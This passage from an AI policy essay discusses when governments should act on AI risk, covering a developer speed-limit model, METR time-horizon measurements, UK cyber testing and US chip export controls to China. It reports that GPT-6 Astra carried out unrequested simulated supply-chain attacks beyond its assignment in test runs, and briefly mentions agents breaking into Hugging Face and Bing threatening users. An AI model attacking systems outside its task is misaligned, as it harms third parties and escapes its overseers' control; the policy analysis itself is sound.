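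The regulator works out how far it would develop the technology in each period if it were in control and had only its own information. It makes that level the cap and recalculates as evidence arrives. In Gans's example with irreversible use and a 35% chance of harm, the cap would be 46% in the first period. If no harm appeared, the probability of harm would fall to about 23% and the regulator would lift the cap to 100%. If harm did appear, the cap would stay at 46%, since nobody could undo the earlier use.

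The cap works because the developer is more eager than society. If the developer stops short of the cap, its private information must be bad enough to overcome that eagerness, so society would want it to stop too. If it reaches the cap, it has done only what the regulator would have done. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee. For a technology with a finite number of levels, they also prove that the cap is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to keep at every later date. A government could therefore adopt it without binding its successors.

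The proof fails if developers are less eager than society. A company that would capture little of the value of a tool for repairing software flaws might develop it too slowly, and a cap would not help. The model also has only one developer, and the regulator has authority over it. If a foreign rival ignores the cap, the regulator has to count the lost lead as a drawback of every slow period. And the cap has to be in force before the technology passes it, so build time matters here too.

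Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and how to enforce it. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the largest models was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. They published this version in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Acemoglu and Lensman's example shows that even without that incident, three years without a disaster would be only weak evidence about the risk in 2023.

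### What four years have taught about takeoff speed

Since 2022, much of the public argument about the pace of AI has relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

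The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained to show where its ability ended. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that three months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of METR's range, where METR warns that the measurements are noisy. Above that point, a higher score could mean the model is much better or only slightly better.

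METR then extended the test with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

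Researchers also disagree about what the horizon measures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated it from 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian dropped this assumption and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If he is right, much of the improvement from GPT-4 to o1 required little gain in ability, whereas the improvement from o1 to Opus 4.6 required a large gain in only 14 months. That would make the recent acceleration more impressive than METR's chart suggests.

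Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR chose tasks that a computer can score automatically, in which mistakes rarely have serious consequences and nobody else is involved. It also compared the models with a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledges most of the ways its tasks differ from real work, but those differences still limit what anyone can infer from the chart.

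Evidence from inside the companies could settle part of this dispute, but so far it is mixed. A September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that were true of the whole industry, a legislature that waited two years would face technology that would otherwise have taken four years to develop.

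In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam relies instead on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. He argues that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Naam's comparison includes little or no data from Anthropic, which has the strongest reported speed-up but, he says, has not released comparable detail.

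METR has also tried to measure AI research in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each further 1% gain in speed, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. AI was cheaper than people only up to a budget that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The test covered one narrow contest in which volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and newer models have since appeared.

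Forecasts remain far apart. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In July 2026, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032, though for a different definition. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May that there was roughly a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement.

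People disagree even more about the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a 2023 study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100. In the base case, the closing probability matters only when a person's estimate of the danger is between 23% and 75%. Two estimates that differ a hundredfold cannot both fall in that range, so many of these people would disagree about timing even if they agreed on how fast the opportunity was closing.

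Uncertainty about takeoff speed has narrowed only in part. A government that chose in late 2024 to wait two years now knows that progress on checkable tasks did not stall, and that the horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. But takeoff speed depends mostly on whether these gains extend to choosing research directions and whether AI-led research will keep speeding itself up, and the government still does not know either.

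### What the cyber tests leave open

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides some of the best independent evidence on AI cyberattacks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) showed in May that models were performing better on its cyber tasks than the trend since 2024 predicted. In September, the institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, using software that others rely on to reach simulated targets outside its assignment. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%.

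These results show that a model can attack, and that it may do so without being asked. But the offence–defence balance also depends on how defenders use the same ability. A software company that finds a flaw with a model still has to write a fix, and its customers have to install it. A hospital with old equipment may take months to do that, and an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't installed the fix. However, a defender can search its own code before releasing it, while most attackers have to wait until the code is public.

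To learn whether attackers or defenders gain, a government would need to know how long organisations take to repair flaws that AI finds, and how often attackers exploit those flaws first. A success rate in a simulated attack doesn't provide either figure. The government would need both figures from before and after a strong model became available.

Gans's argument is strongest here, because laboratory tests of a model can't show how quickly thousands of organisations repair their software. To learn that, some defenders have to use the model. Giving it first to a limited group of them, on the developer's own servers, resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, since it produces evidence about defence while keeping the model out of most attackers' hands.

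We have much less doubt now that AI can carry out serious attacks than when Bengio and colleagues wrote. The uncertainty about the balance now concerns how fast institutions respond rather than what models can do, so more capability tests will probably not reduce it much.

### How much proof a policy needs

During California's debate over SB 1047 in 2024, opponents began to ask for "evidence-based" AI policy. Transformer observed at the time that this implied governments should leave catastrophic risks alone until there was more evidence of them. Several members of Congress from California wrote to the governor that there was little scientific evidence of such harm, and the governor's veto message also called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

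Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 others made the demand more carefully in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024). They argue that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", because major legislation based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that a high standard of proof favours action on some risks over others. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they find open prejudice in a model sooner than subtle bias. There is also no direct evidence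 of an unprecedented danger until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings.

Casper and colleagues also compare the debate with earlier ones over tobacco, acid rain and climate change, in which industries called for more research to postpone regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that companies can misuse a demand for proof, but not that people who demand proof about AI are wrong. Companies can also gain from exaggeration. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, and those shares may have been more attractive because of reports that its models are speeding up research.

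Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

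They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, the European Union had 14 of them at least in part, while the United States had only a government AI institute. Legal duties matter because companies otherwise have an incentive not to put dangers in writing. Lawyers routinely warn them that an engineer's email about a possible defect can decide a lawsuit. If every developer has to document its risks, and courts can compare the documents, a company gains less by staying silent.

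Two objections are that these rules burden developers and that they lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply to the first that large developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. To the second, they reply that if legislators later go further because of what the reports show, the evidence will have served its purpose. The reply about burden is weaker for small companies, which have made no such promises, so it depends on a threshold that exempts them.

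By 2025 the two camps had moved closer together. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues called for more testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, they also want governments to help scientists reach a consensus. All of these proposals would fit easily into Casper and colleagues' list.

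They still differ over how much proof to require for a commitment. The model in the previous section gives one way to set the standard. Acting now is better once the probability of danger exceeds

*C* / [*C* + *hB* + (1 − *h*)*L*].

With the base numbers, a government needs to be 75% sure before acting if the measure will certainly stay available. That threshold falls to 52% if the chance of closing is 20%, and to 32% if the chance is 60%. A high standard of proof is therefore reasonable for a commitment that will still be available later, but it becomes hard to justify as the chance of closing rises. Bommasani and colleagues are right that the standard should also rise with *C*, the cost of a false alarm.

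In the same model, a reporting rule that raises the chance of learning from 50% to 75% is worth 4.5, about a fifth of the value of acting now, if the opportunity to adopt the measure cannot close. If there is a 30% chance that it closes, the rule is worth almost nothing, because even with the extra evidence, waiting is hardly better than acting now. Governments therefore gain most from reporting rules they adopt early, while they still have time to use the results.

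### When decisive evidence comes too late

A fast takeoff may look like ordinary progress until it is nearly over. Suppose that under ordinary progress, some measure of AI capability doubles every four months. In a fast takeoff, the first doubling also takes four months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before because AI does more of the research.

| Months from now | Steady doubling | Accelerating |
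|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times today's level | 10 times |
| 24 | 64 times | 415 times |
| 36 | 512 times | 3.8 million times |

No real process would follow the last column for long, since chips, electricity and experiments would limit it. But the first two rows show why the two cases are hard to tell apart. After a year, they differ by about 30%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. After two years, they differ by a factor of more than six, only slightly more than the ratio of METR's upper bound (66 hours) to its central estimate (12 hours). Combining results from many models would reveal the difference sooner than a single result would, though probably not by much more than a few months.

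A government that became convinced in month 24 would have about a year left. That would be enough time to get a reporting rule working, but not to build a licensing agency that takes two years to set up. The government would have had to decide on the agency by month 12, when the evidence was still ambiguous. In Fisher and Hanemann's terms, the critical period would have ended before the evidence became convincing.

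If progress is steady, on the other hand, the government can wait two years, learn this, and still have time to build the agency. Waiting thus tends to give useful evidence when takeoff is slow and a late start would have been fine anyway. If Naam is right about research inside OpenAI and Google, progress is closer to steady, and waiting is less risky than METR's charts suggest.

The government could also look for signs that appear before the acceleration itself. The most direct are how much of the research inside the leading companies AI already does and how much that speeds the research up. Outsiders now learn this from figures the companies choose to publish and from a heavily redacted study. A law requiring developers to report such figures every few months could let a government see an acceleration while it still had time to build something, though it would not slow takeoff.

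## How chip export controls lose force, and what their timing changed

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and it has tightened, loosened or rewritten those restrictions every year since. They provide the longest record in AI policy of a government using a chokepoint. Most of the dates and some of the quantities are public, so we can see how soon each control lost force and what the delays let through.

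### Why chips are a chokepoint

Leading AI chips depend on a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Almost all of it comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the software for designing chips, according to Xataka's *Huawei acelera su plan para diseñar chips sin depender de Occidente*. The US government controls exports by American companies and also claims authority over many foreign-made chips whose production relies on American technology.

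The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). International networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because it is easiest to use the hub that everyone else uses. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut rivals off from it (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what they do there (the "panopticon effect"). Cutting rivals off can make them harder to watch, since a company that can no longer buy from American suppliers no longer shows those suppliers what it is building.

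"A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation" (2024), by Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models how countries respond to the threat of losing access to a foreign supplier. A country that buys from a dominant foreign supplier gets a better or cheaper product, but the supplier's government can threaten to cut it off. The country may therefore pay extra for a worse substitute to weaken the threat. Each use of a chokepoint makes the threat more credible, which gives other countries more reason to pay for substitutes.

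Clayton and colleagues also find that this power rises disproportionately as a supplier approaches total control. A standard trade formula illustrates why. If buyers can switch between suppliers with elasticity σ, losing a supplier that receives a share *s* of their spending multiplies the cost of the input by (1 − *s*)^(−1/(σ − 1)). If we assume σ = 3, losing a supplier with 95% of the market multiplies the cost by 4.5, but losing one with 34% multiplies it by only 1.2. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the company's former share of China's AI chip market at 95%. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% in the first half of 2026, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

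The comparison exaggerates how much power Washington has lost. Nvidia's share fell largely because Washington stopped it from selling its best chips. The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can produce as much as buyers want, but Chinese chipmakers cannot, mainly because they too depend on foreign memory and machines.

### Ways around a control

Buyers stock up when they expect an export control. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory ahead of expected American restrictions, which came that December. ASML, which makes lithography machines, saw a similar rush. China's share of its machine sales rose from about a seventh in 2022 to nearly half in early 2024, although some of these deliveries filled older orders. Stockpiled machines weaken a control for longer than stockpiled chips, because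 a lithography machine can produce chips for well over a decade, while an AI chip is outdated within a few years.

A control also needs a technical definition, and a manufacturer can design a product that falls just outside it. Nvidia has done this twice for the Chinese market.

Other chips reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips to China with the processing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is undocumented. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges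 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any.

Chinese companies can also rent time on chips abroad, for example in a Malaysian data centre, without importing anything. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made before the latest rule, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the quantities behind these shares, with China renting about 1 million of a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents and the institute expecting this to grow to 2.8 million of 8.8 million.

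Such estimates are rough. In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the rented share at more than a third. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and estimated about a fifth. Counting only compute that developers can use to train the most advanced models raises the share to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, because the rented chips sit in much larger clusters.

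Making the product domestically is the slowest way around an export control and the only one that removes the chokepoint. A government can close the other routes with a better rule or more inspectors. It cannot recover chips that have already arrived, but it can still cut off rented compute, because access ends when the data centre stops providing the service.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

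The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the first rule in October 2022. It covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. The main limit applied only to chips with both high processing power and very fast links to other chips. Large training runs need thousands of linked chips, so officials had reason to think that limiting link speed would be enough.

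About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processing power as the restricted A100 but slower links to other chips. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a revision that took effect on 17 November. The revision covered both chips, as Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports, because BIS had dropped the link-speed test and set the limits by processing power alone.

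There is no public count of the chips sold during that year, but some were still useful more than a year after the gap closed. In December 2024, DeepSeek released the base model mentioned earlier, a leading Chinese model that it reported training on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had found ways to work around the chips' slow links.

The 2023 revision left two other gaps. One allowed Nvidia's H20, which had far less processing power than the H100 but fast memory, so it was weak for training but good at running finished models. BIS let Nvidia sell it in China until April 2025.

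The other gap concerned rented chips. The revision barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly cover a foreign data centre that let a Chinese company use its chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose up the list of importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS knew about the problem, since it sought public comments in 2023 on how to treat rented computing. It had also long advised companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

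In December 2024, BIS added more chipmaking equipment to the controls through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The same rule covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The industry knew by 2022 that advanced AI chips needed this memory, so the control could have come two years earlier.

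The delay allowed Chinese companies to build up stocks, but it did not give them time to develop a good substitute. ServerNews reports that Epoch AI still considers the HBM shortage the main obstacle to raising Chinese chip production in 2026. A late control can therefore keep much of its force where the product is hard to copy. In terms of the earlier model, *h* was close to zero for HBM over those two years and close to one for the link-speed limit.

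### Four reversals in 2025

The outgoing Biden administration published two more rules in January 2025. One was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry due-diligence rule. It required foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, to presume that an advanced chip was subject to control unless they could show otherwise. A few months earlier, researchers had found that the foundry TSMC had made processors that ended up in Huawei's AI chips, apparently through an intermediary.

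One way to show otherwise was self-certification, which let foundries and packaging companies clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence, according to ChinaTalk. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed a cut-off date in the rule. It did not close the self-certification route until November. TSMC and Samsung then began to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, which suggests that companies had been using the route. ChinaTalk does not estimate how many data-centre chips went through it.

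The other January rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that divided countries into tiers. It would also have made it a violation to lease restricted chips abroad to Chinese customers, according to TechSpot. But exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration took office within days of the rule's publication. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that BIS formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026.

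As a result, the United States lost about 18 months of control over rented compute. ChinaTalk counts about 0.7 million H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. That is more than the median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Some of this compute would have been added even under the Diffusion Rule, because some operators would have obtained licences or hidden their customers. A narrower rule covering only leasing might have survived the change of administration, because critics mostly objected to the limits on friendly countries.

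In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter when the ban began, and took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that by then Chinese regulators had begun to steer state-backed buyers away from the H20, and that many cancelled their contracts. The ban had lasted about three months, and lifting it did not restore the Chinese market for the H20.

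In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which performs roughly six times as well as the H20, to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware, officials had concluded that selling China the H200, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, could slow its effort to make its own chips without giving up the American lead. They reached this conclusion four months after Beijing had turned buyers away from the H20.

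### What the H200 licences let through

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. The bureau had presumed that it would refuse licences to export these chips to China, but now it would review each application individually. The rule limited a product's sales to China to half of its sales for use in the United States, and it required buyers to screen their own customers for unauthorised remote use.

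By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) gives these figures and cautions that approved chips were not necessarily sold. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have increased China's total compute, as estimated by the Institute for Progress, by about a fifth.

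Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, that is roughly 70,000 to 95,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved. There may also have been sales in earlier quarters. Nvidia then stopped shipping and did not explain why. Izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю* reports that Beijing had meanwhile restricted imports of the H200 to reduce dependence on American technology.

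### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS issued the rule on renting on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". The rule came days after Huang had resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Nvidia's board reinstated him a week later, after Trump intervened.

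Total processing performance (TPP) is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so National Law Review calculates that the limit is equivalent to 758 H100s. The H800 has about the same processing power, so the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used would be almost three times the limit. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

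Suppliers also need a licence to send almost any advanced chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. If a data centre won't identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS left gaps in this rule too. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could move its work from Johor to Virginia. It also exempts chips that a customer uses only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products a user sees. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A broad reading of the exemption could let through a large share of the compute the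 rule is meant to stop.

The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited such renting. That reading would make past business illegal and conflicts with BIS's earlier advice on computing services. A court could hold that Congress has to pass a law first.

Even so, the rule had effects within weeks. Nvidia paused orders in four Southeast Asian countries. The Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed its next models, and data centres in the region had unused capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Some of this may come from confusion. A cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Business could therefore partly recover once BIS publishes guidance.

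### What China can make for itself

Huawei makes the leading Chinese AI chips. It expects its Ascend 960DT training chip to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026). DeepSeek plans to train its next main model on the older Ascend 950. Each Huawei chip is weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects thousands of them into one system. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a cluster of up to 8,192 chips.

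Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the processing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide. Huawei looks much closer to catching up in IDC's figures for China, where it shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Nvidia shipped 678,000. But Nvidia sells most of its output outside China, and its best chips are much more powerful than Huawei's.

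SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes the processors for these chips. By pushing older machines to their limits, it can produce 7-nanometre chips, which are a generation or two behind the 3-nanometre processors in leading phones. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its total capacity was about 10% higher than a year earlier. It uses much of that capacity to make older kinds of chips, so we can't infer from either figure how many AI processors it can make.

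Chinese memory has advanced faster, but not yet in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind AI most needs. CXMT, the main Chinese producer, reported third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times the figure a year earlier. Its chief executive attributed the growth to higher output and a worldwide shortage that had raised prices, so export controls explain at most part of it. CXMT's new products in September were memory for phones and similar devices, not HBM.

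Lithography is the hardest part to replace. Shanghai Micro Electronics showed a model of a new "dry" lithography machine at a trade fair in November, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). Advanced processors need either extreme ultraviolet machines or immersion machines, which print finer patterns through a layer of water. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It had not yet produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. Even an analyst quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) said the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck.

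Huawei is also replacing American and European design software, and it promises to match the most advanced chips by 2031 without using Western technology. It has not yet demonstrated this in a commercial product. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China will make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strong.

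### Does early denial compound?

Supporters of strict controls argue that denying a rival compute now harms it more than denying it later. A developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, sells less and learns less about building large systems, so it starts the next year further behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that if China bought three million H200s in 2026, its own chipmakers could not match that much computing power before 2028 or 2029. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also argues that the time to set the terms of the competition is limited.

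The council's estimate is plausible, but it also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output would not bring it to half of Nvidia's by 2027. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. If Huawei makes nearly 4% as much as Nvidia, a hundredfold increase would bring it to nearly four times Nvidia's present output.

Whether the effect of an export denial grows over time depends on the product. The Institute for Progress expected China's compute to grow by a factor of 1.9 in a year. At that rate, a shipment equal to 15% of China's compute today would equal about 8% a year later and 4% the year after. Losing a batch of chips therefore matters less over time, unless the developer would have used them to gain something lasting, such as customers or better methods. Losing a lithography machine matters for much longer, because the buyer also loses every chip it would have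 made. The argument for acting early is strongest for machines and weaker for chips than its supporters suggest.

Shortages also lead Chinese laboratories to learn how to work with less. DeepSeek's work with slow links is one example, and Asia Society reports that Chinese laboratories have reorganised themselves around limited compute. However, AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

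### Did the controls hasten self-sufficiency?

Supporters of selling older chips to China argue that buyers who can get good American chips have less reason to buy worse Chinese ones, which leaves Huawei with less money for research. The buyers' engineers also keep writing software for Nvidia's system, CUDA, which makes switching expensive. If the US government cuts off the supply, supporters argue, it protects Huawei from American competition.

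But China's drive for self-sufficiency is much older than the 2022 rule. The state set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and the 2015 industrial plan "Made in China 2025" led to a target of meeting 70% of the country's demand for chips by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. The research firm TechInsights reported in July 2022, three months before the rule, that SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips. US restrictions on the Chinese companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 probably added urgency, but the 2014 fund came before both.

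This history rules out the strongest version of the argument, that China would have stayed content with American chips, but the controls may still have sped up an existing effort. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes a large Chinese programme for computing infrastructure as "partly in response" to the American controls. Before 2022, the state could fund Chinese AI chips, but it could not make private companies want them when Nvidia's were better. Huawei, Cambricon and others now have customers who report faults and whose purchases fund the next design. The controls' effect is hard to measure because the worldwide AI boom began within weeks of the first rule and would have increased Chinese chip sales anyway.

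Even if the controls sped up China's domestic chip development, selling older chips might not slow it down. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 within weeks of the American reversal, and it restricted the H200 after Washington had approved it. When considering the H200, Chinese regulators discussed requiring companies to buy domestic chips as well. As long as Beijing decides how many American chips come in, it can let its companies buy enough to keep up and still reserve part of the market for Huawei. This seems to me the best evidence against selling older chips, although it comes from only two episodes.

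The effect also differs along the supply chain. China can respond to a ban on chips fairly quickly by buying and improving its own designs. Developing its own lithography machines and HBM takes far longer, and RAND found in *Full Stack* (2025) that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment create bottlenecks that are hard to overcome even with massive state support. ASML's chief executive warns that further restrictions would only speed up his Chinese rivals. He may be right, but ASML has a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, since it expected about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. Chinese toolmakers also had state backing long before ASML lost any customers.

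### Holding a control in reserve

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that Washington may have left renting open on purpose. Doing so let the United States see what Chinese technology companies were doing, preserved business for American suppliers and kept an option for later. AI Futures Project similarly says that the White House can tighten restrictions on chips in general once it takes an AI arms race more seriously.

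Rented compute suits this strategy unusually well because nobody can stockpile it and the United States can end access within months. Waiting also made a cut-off stronger, since China's dependence on rented compute was growing. The Institute for Progress forecast that a cut-off at the end of 2026 would remove a quarter of China's compute, and that one a year later would remove a third.

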